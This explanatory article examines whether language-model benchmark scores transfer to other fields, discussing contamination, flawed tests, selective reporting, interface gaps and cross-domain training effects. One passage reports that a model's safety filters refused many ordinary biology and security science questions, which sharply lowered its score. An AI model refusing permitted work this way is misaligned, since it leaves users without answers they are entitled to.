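# Whether a language model's results on hard expert problems carry over to other fields

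## What is inferred from a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of hard expert problems in mathematics, code and science, and the newest models solve most of those problems. Developers publish the scores in their release announcements, and readers in other professions draw conclusions from them about their own work.

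One such reader could be a groundwater hydrologist who has read that models score near the maximum on graduate science questions and can solve research-level mathematics problems. She wonders whether to trust one with her pumping-test data. In a pumping test, a crew pumps a well at a steady rate for hours or days and records how far the water level falls in that well and in others nearby. She uses this fall, called drawdown, to work out how easily the ground passes water and how much it stores. A town may set its pumping limit by her figures, so an error could lead it to set the wrong limit.

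### Three benchmarks and their top scores

Drawing conclusions from benchmark scores is a much older practice than language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces it to a 1987 speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on which the AI methods of the day did no better than simple statistics. The result helped dry up funding for the field. A neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 revived it.

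Scoring a language model is mostly automatic. A script sends each question with a standard instruction, extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with the stored answer and reports the share that match. Replies vary from run to run, so Epoch AI, a research institute that runs several benchmarks, runs most models 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond and publishes the mean with a margin of error. The script can also miss answers that are not written in the required form. For this reason, three older models scored between 13% and 15% on this four-choice test, where random guessing would average 25%.

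GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access, while people who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part, made up of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. In *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an archived table that the testing company Vals AI last updated on 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is second by a margin equivalent to half a question. The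 95% is not directly comparable with the experts' 65%, because the experts' figure covers all 448 questions and Diamond leaves out every question that either of its expert checkers missed.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original research-level problems in fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry, which Epoch AI built with more than 70 mathematicians. Its top level, Tier 4, began as 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects, and Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems by May 2026, a record at the time. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the system's developers did not see the problems.

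The broadest of the three is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly a thousand contributors wrote them, drawn by co-authorship and a prize fund of $500,000. The questions include how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and which syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm are closed. About 24% are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer, which a second language model compares with the stored one. About 14% include an image. The organisers first tried every candidate question on leading models and threw out those that the models could answer. About 13,000 remained, and human reviewers chose the final set from them. After this filtering, the first scores were predictably low, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without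 images.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has the highest score of late 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 74.2% for the model with tools (software it can call on while it works), 67.7% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. All three figures come from Anthropic, which makes two of the models and competes with the maker of the third.

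GPQA Diamond contains questions that experts agree on and outsiders get wrong, and Humanity's Last Exam contains questions that the models of 2024 could not answer. Because neither set is a random sample of a field, a score of 95% or 74% is the share of that benchmark's questions a model answered correctly, not the share of graduate science it has mastered.

### The number the hydrologist wants

A benchmark score measures a model's chance of success on the benchmark's tasks. Someone considering the model for her own work needs to know the chance that it gives a result she would accept on a task drawn at random from that work, in the software she would use. She can use the score only as an estimate of that chance, and how good the estimate is depends on how the benchmark's tasks are related to hers.

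Even within one field, a model's success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model handles 95% of textbook-like pumping tests and 40% of tests in fractured rock, where water moves through cracks and the standard formulas fit badly. For a consultant whose jobs are 80% textbook-like and 20% in fractured rock, it would succeed 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% of the time. For a colleague with the opposite mix, the same model would succeed 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51% of the time.

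A published score's margin of error does not cover how well the result carries over to another field. For 189 correct answers out of 198, the usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 1.5 percentage points. That is roughly how far the score would move if the same authors wrote another 198 questions of the same kind and filtered them in the same way. Interpreting drawdown records is a different kind of task, and the formula does not account for the difference.

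It helps to put some intermediate success rates between the published score and the number she wants.

| Rate | Tasks | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | The published benchmark questions | The tester's |
| B | New questions of the same kind, in the same subject | The tester's |
| C | New questions of the same kind, in groundwater hydrology | The tester's |
| D | Pumping-test jobs as they arrive on her desk | The tester's |
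| E | The same jobs | Hers |

By plain arithmetic,

E = A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (E − D).

The benchmark gives A. Anyone who sees a score of 95% and expects 95% on pumping tests is assuming that the four differences add up to zero. Each difference could be positive or negative, and each is a separate step in the inference with its own kind of evidence.

### From the score to skill in the tested subject

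B − A is the gap between the published questions and fresh ones like them. Wrong answers in the key can cause this gap, and so can contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Outsiders often cannot rule out contamination. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI held back 50 for independent testing. The two organisations replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

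Even a score that holds up on new questions may reflect an ability other than the one the benchmark is said to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. FrontierMath, for example, gives credit for a correct final answer to a math problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far benchmarks of this type test reasoning at all, since a model can also reach a right answer by memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut. FrontierMath uses problems designed to be hard to guess, which limits one such shortcut. The difference between reasoning well and reaching a right answer matters to the hydrologist because she has to defend the steps of an analysis as well as the result.

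### From the tested subject to another

C − B reflects a change of subject while the form of the question stays the same. Its size depends largely on how the model acquired its skill, so the reader needs a few terms from training.

The first stage of training, on an enormous body of text, produces a base model, which can continue any passage. It contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been specifically trained to answer questions as an assistant.

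Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into the product people use. Benchmark scores usually come from this later version. For example, Epoch AI tested the Instruct version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but not the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is post-training in which the model learns to imitate written example answers. A developer could use it to improve a model's hydrology by paying practitioners to write up a few thousand pumping-test analyses.

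In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries problems, an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or run code against tests.

The training distribution is the range of tasks and texts that a model was trained on, and researchers call a task far from it out of distribution. Textbook exercises on the flow of water to a well are common in print and very probably lie inside the distribution of any large model. A driller's handwritten log of a well test interrupted twice by generator failures, in a rock type with few published cases, may well lie outside it. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for a hydrologist to know whether her own files fall inside the distribution.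 She hopes for transfer, which is an improvement in one domain (a field of work with its own facts, methods and standards for a good answer) that comes from training in another.

### From a posed question to a job

The writer of a benchmark question has already decided what to ask, supplied the relevant facts and made sure that there is one right answer. Phan and colleagues, for example, required precise, unambiguous questions with short answers that are easy to check, and they banned open-ended questions.

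A posed question in hydrology would include a pumping rate, a distance, a table of drawdowns and the assumption that the water-bearing layer is uniform and sealed above and below. The answer would be one number. A hydrologist on the job must first notice that the water level was already falling before the pump came on, or that a farmer's well half a kilometre away started up on the second afternoon. When the drawdown curve flattens, she must decide whether water is leaking in from the layer above or arriving from a nearby river, though the curve alone may fit both explanations. She must also say how sure she is. D − C is the effect of these additional tasks on the success rate.

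Phan and colleagues similarly write that high accuracy on their own benchmark would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

### From the laboratory's set-up to hers

The last difference, E − D, comes from everything around the model. The software around a model in a test or product, including its tools, memory, instructions and limits, is usually called a harness. For its Tier 4 record, *AI co-mathematician* used its developers' own tools and set no limit on model calls or generated text. Anthropic's table shows most models at their highest available effort setting. A subscriber who pastes a spreadsheet into a chat window works under different conditions, though they are not worse in every respect, since she can respond to requests for clarification and have the model try again.

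Evaluation settings can change a score substantially. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. Such gaps seem uncommon. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025, most agreed closely.

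Claude Fable 5's score varied more, because its safety filters block many questions that touch on biology or computer security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. How refusals are handled also affects customers. On the product page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic explains that most Claude applications automatically pass flagged queries to another model, but customers who connect their own software to the model have to configure this themselves.

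### Checking the whole inference at once

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on another task that matters. It concerns the whole route from A to E, and researchers can study it without measuring each difference along the way. Anthropic's table contains an example. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by 65.6% to 57.2%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which the table lists under agentic scientific research (work in which the model acts through software over many steps), Astra leads by 68.1% to 52.6%. A laboratory that chose between the two by their exam scores would have picked the weaker model for that kind of work. Fable 5.1 ran with its safety filters on, which may explain part of the reversal, and two models are far too few to estimate predictive validity. A proper estimate needs many models, each with a benchmark score and a measured result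 on the work in question. For the hydrologist, that work would be pumping-test analyses checked by her or someone with her training.

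## When a score overstates skill in its own subject

Before the hydrologist asks whether a score carries over to groundwater, she needs to know whether it is accurate for the subject the benchmark tests. This depends mostly on B − A, the gap between scores on the published questions and on new ones of the same kind. Software repair has the best-documented cases because OpenAI audited two of its widely used benchmarks in 2026 and published the results.

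### Questions the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Tests that the model cannot see then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. The projects and their original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on such code. A model trained on a fix may be able to reproduce it without working out what was wrong.

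OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes why the company came to suspect that scores on this benchmark overstated models' coding skill. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

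OpenAI then tested directly whether models remembered the benchmark's tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, correct fix and tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, another model rated how much the reply revealed about the task. Because GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its questions, a model also checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

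All three models had memorized some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and reproduced a programmer's comment from the fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected line of code, its line number, and details of the task's description.

OpenAI published examples of the affected tasks but no count, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it added. As a rough guide to scale, the 31 near-impossible tasks would be worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, though memory may not explain all of them. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

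Developers can look for overlap between training tasks and benchmark questions before they train a model. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one such check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions.

The comparison is meant to find identical passages, near-duplicates and reworded questions. Such a check requires access to the training data and covers only the tasks compared, so the questions may still have appeared in an earlier stage of training. Outsiders have to probe the finished model, as OpenAI did, or use unpublished questions.

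### Faulty questions and answer keys

A benchmark score can be too low because a wrong answer key or an overly strict test marks correct work as a failure. It can also be too high because a test is lax enough to pass incomplete work.

To find tests in SWE-bench Verified that were too strict, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

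The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct repairs every time but never guessed the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination helps a model exceed this limit, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the names and features that the hidden tests require.

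In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. They most often chose lax tests as the main fault, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

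By the engineers' figures, about 25% of the benchmark's tasks have strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, not counting those with lax tests. A model that failed all of these would score at most about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or by remembering the original code. OpenAI's February probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in Verified.

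Mathematics benchmarks have faults as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or deleted. Scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement. The old version was therefore still useful for choosing between models, but its percentages understated the skill of all of them. The AI co-mathematician's record dates from May, so it is not comparable with scores on the corrected set.

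Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. The research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that published research directly contradicted the stored answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model would have to give those answers to get full marks. The criticism had little visible effect on developers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after FutureHouse's report.

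### Practice for the format

A model can also score higher by practising a type of question, without having seen the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to the first stage of training. Newer models might also score higher simply because they used more computation, so the researchers fitted this formula:

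accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the amount of computation below which a model only guesses, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and α is how quickly accuracy rises with computation. θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

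The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

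A further experiment changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These normally score a base model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage on that measure. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. Because the questions were the same in both formats, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

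The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as exam technique, so giving models equal practice may also remove real differences in skill. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to the hydrologist, since a model's advantage in picking from four options won't help her with a drawdown record.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without extra practice, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average, ignoring ties (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.52). After equal practice, they agreed about 88% of the time (τ = 0.76). The study covered only fairly small models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method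 also requires retraining each model, so it is more useful to a company planning to adapt a model than to someone with a chatbot subscription.

### What developers choose to report

Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer of one model reports only its five most favourable comparisons, that model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average.

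Outsiders seldom know which results a developer left out, but they can study the ones it published. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks named in announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. This makes models difficult to compare from the announcements alone.

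The choice of subjects was also narrow. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks include mathematics, which accounts for 41.7% of the subject labels Baack and colleagues gave to this group. Benchmarks with general-sounding names have the same bias. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while engineering makes up 4%. Across five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the science discipline closest to hydrology is geography, with 879 of about 42,000 questions.

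Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under headings such as "Reasoning", so a high reasoning score may be a programming result.

The study covers announcements from a single year and leaves out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release. It cannot establish that developers hid poor results, but it shows that a hydrologist reading these announcements would find plenty of evidence about mathematics and very little about her own field.

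### The programming interface and the chat window

Testers usually send questions to a model through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to it directly. Most people use a chat window instead, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. The effect of these additions on the model's results is part of the difference E − D, but researchers can measure it with ordinary benchmark questions.

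Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared API and chat-window answers from seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user). They sent each question to both the API and the chat window within seconds, and repeated this five times, each time in a new conversation. The researchers turned off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools, and graded both sets of answers the same way.

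Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which is about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Some individual gaps were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat window on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Answers in the chat window were also slightly less consistent, with repeated runs agreeing 94.8% of the time, versus 96.9% through the API.

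The models also ranked differently in the API and chat results, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.52. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the models scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Small leads near the top of a table are therefore the least likely to hold when the set-up changes.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat window, but it barely changed the accuracy gap. Adjusting the models' other settings did not explain the gap either.

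The companies do not disclose exactly which model answers in a chat window, so part of the gap may come from different versions. The researchers also switched off tools that might have helped in ordinary use. Their average gap of 3.4 points is evidence that the set-up matters, but the hydrologist cannot correct a published score by subtracting it.

### What to check in a published score

Readers need the date of a score to know whether the test came before or after a known correction, and whether the questions were already public when the developer trained the model. They also need the model's exact name, its effort setting and the version of the test. FrontierMath scores from before 12 June 2026, for example, cover a different set of problems from later scores.

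The harness used to run a test can also affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers make choices at every stage that can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare. For example, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so its newer scores are not directly comparable with its older ones or with a developer's score on the full set. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

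A score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model solves a task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. That figure is useful to someone who can recognise the correct attempt, as a programmer with good tests often can. A hydrologist with three different estimates of how easily the ground passes water may not know which to trust, so the score on a single attempt is more useful to her. Limits on length also affect scores. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI ends an attempt after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

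Finally, a reader can check who ran the test and whether anyone else got the same result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it reproduced OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro figures for GPT-5.4 with the same agent software, and it documents its hardware. The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran the benchmark correctly, but both organisations used the same tasks, including those that OpenAI's audit classed as broken.

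## What training on mathematics and code does for other subjects

A program cannot check most pumping-test analyses the way it can check mathematics and code, so the hydrologist has to hope that training on those two subjects also improves a model's work in hydrology. This transfer strongly affects C − B, the effect of a change of subject. Since 2025, several research groups have measured transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

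### One round of training

Most of these groups used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The formula here follows Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. The model first writes several answers to the same problem. A checking program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates each answer's advantage A, which is how much better that answer did than the group as a whole:

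A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap keeps each adjustment small. With a cap of 20%, for example, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value adds nothing more to the training objective in that update.

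Rare successes have the largest effect. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, but if six are right, each has an advantage of about 0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So a model learns only from practice problems that it solves some of the time, though that learning may help it with other problems that it could not solve before.

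The reward in this training depends only on the final result, and every token in an answer has the same advantage. If a right answer contains two errors that cancel out, training makes both more likely. The training may therefore improve a model's steps less than its results, which matters to a hydrologist who has to defend each step of an analysis.

### What can carry over

Checking a result, going back when an approach fails, and splitting a problem into parts help a model reach right answers on many kinds of problem. Training on mathematics can strengthen these habits. In hydrology, for example, a model that routinely checks units may notice that a pumping rate is in litres per second when the formula needs cubic metres per day.

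Training on mathematics problems does not teach a model facts about groundwater, because no reward depends on knowing how wells behave in a particular limestone or how the local regulator wants a consultant to report uncertainty. If the model did not learn this in its first stage of training, it needs to get it from further training in the field or from documents the user supplies.

Because a model uses the same parameters for every subject, training on one subject can help or harm another. Yang and colleagues estimate this side effect with a standard approximation. Let g₁ be the gradient for mathematics, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each parameter would alter the model's loss (a measure of its error) on mathematics problems. Let g₂ be the same list for hydrology. After a training step of size η on mathematics,

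change in hydrology loss ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, a step that improves mathematics also improves hydrology. If it is close to zero, the step makes little difference to hydrology, and if it is negative, the step makes hydrology worse. Yang and colleagues measured how well the gradients of six domains, not including hydrology, lined up during training. The values were all small, so the team used them only to rank the domains.

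A model needs medical knowledge to choose the right formula for a dose or risk score before it can do the arithmetic. In *MedCalc-R1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model only for getting close to the right number had drawbacks, including unstable training and limited accuracy. They added a reward for writing out the formula, which a separate program verifies, and they report higher accuracy than existing methods. A hydrologist analyzing a pumping test must also choose a formula, for a sealed, leaky or fractured layer, before calculating anything.

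### Tests in medicine, law and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far training on mathematics and code carries over to professional subjects. It compared 18 publicly available models after reinforcement learning with the same models before it. Of the 16 benchmarks, four test mathematics, seven test code, and five, which the paper calls knowledge-intensive, cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

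Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points on average in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests. Training on either mathematics or code improved results in the other. Models trained only on code gained 15.44 points in mathematics, more than the 9.49 they gained in code.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in code and lost 23 on everything else, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points on both. Different teams trained the 18 models with different data and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mathematics training.

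In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in code and one in knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.81 on the others. It improved in code, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. A different model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere after the same mathematics training. In both cases, the gain in mathematics was about 5 points larger than the change elsewhere, but whether the other subjects improved or got worse depended on the starting model.

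The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have too little in common for training in some to help with the rest. Their example is a model trained on finance, whose score fell from 6.42% to 4.84% on a legal benchmark and from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical one. These figures are weak evidence about law or medicine. Each PubMedQA question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. Scores this low probably mean that most replies were not in a form the scoring program could parse.

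To find out why mathematics and code help each other, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, calculating, verifying and so on. They then compared the mix of steps between domains using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive tasks. By this measure, mathematics has more in common with professional subjects than code does. Planning took up more of the reasoning in mathematics and code, while establishing the context took up more in the knowledge-intensive tasks. The labels describe only one model's reasoning and don't show whether it knew the necessary facts.

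### Imitation and reinforcement on the same problems

A developer can also teach mathematics by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems, starting both times from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. For SFT, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and the researchers supplied only the answer key.

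| Test | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two methods improved the model's mathematics by about the same amount, but SFT made it much worse at following instructions and somewhat worse at code and medicine. Reinforcement learning improved its results on every test in the table. The gain in medicine was only 2.6 points, compared with 27.4 on MATH500, consistent with the weak transfer to professional subjects in *Breaking Barriers*.

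Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and summarised the results with a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher index values. However, a relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a test with a low starting score can account for most of the average. Because the reinforcement-learning model in the table started at only 10.7% on the planning test, that test accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain across the four non-mathematics reasoning tests. The individual scores are therefore a better guide than the index.

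The researchers then looked at how much each method had changed the model's choice of words. In an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, the reinforcement-learning model chose only 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked lower, while the SFT model chose 158. The SFT model's were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. It had learned a style of working along with the mathematics and used it in an email, where it did not help.

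In the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it wrote itself. They found that this works with either reinforcement learning or supervised learning, so reinforcement may not be the reason for the difference. Training a model on its own answers changes little else about its behaviour, because it was already fairly likely to produce them. Imitating another model's solutions changes much more, because they contain many choices the first model would seldom make.

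Later results fit this explanation. In *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model improved on every measured test outside mathematics after supervised training on a selection of its own mathematics answers. Imitating all of its successful answers raised its scores further on two coding tests and one test of following instructions. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to find counterexamples to false theorems. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, it scored 83% before training, 82% after supervised training alone and 88% after reinforcement learning. The model already wrote GSM8K answers in the right form, so the five-point gain is probably a real improvement in mathematics.

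Buyers usually can't use this distinction, because commercial developers combine several kinds of post-training and rarely describe the mix in detail. It matters more to an organisation that wants to adapt an open model to hydrology. If the organisation trains the model to imitate a few thousand expert reports, it should check afterwards that the model can still write code and follow instructions.

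### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Training in one subject may help most in subjects where the model is already strong. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on sets of 3,000 problems, each drawn from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it). They kept training until scores levelled off, so that gains from merely learning to follow the instructions would not be mistaken for transfer.

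Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from another domain, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the first stage of training, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three domains. This is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of exposure to each domain, so some other difference between the domains could be responsible.

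If exposure is the reason, the hydrologist should expect transfer to help more with textbook exercises than with a driller's handwritten log.

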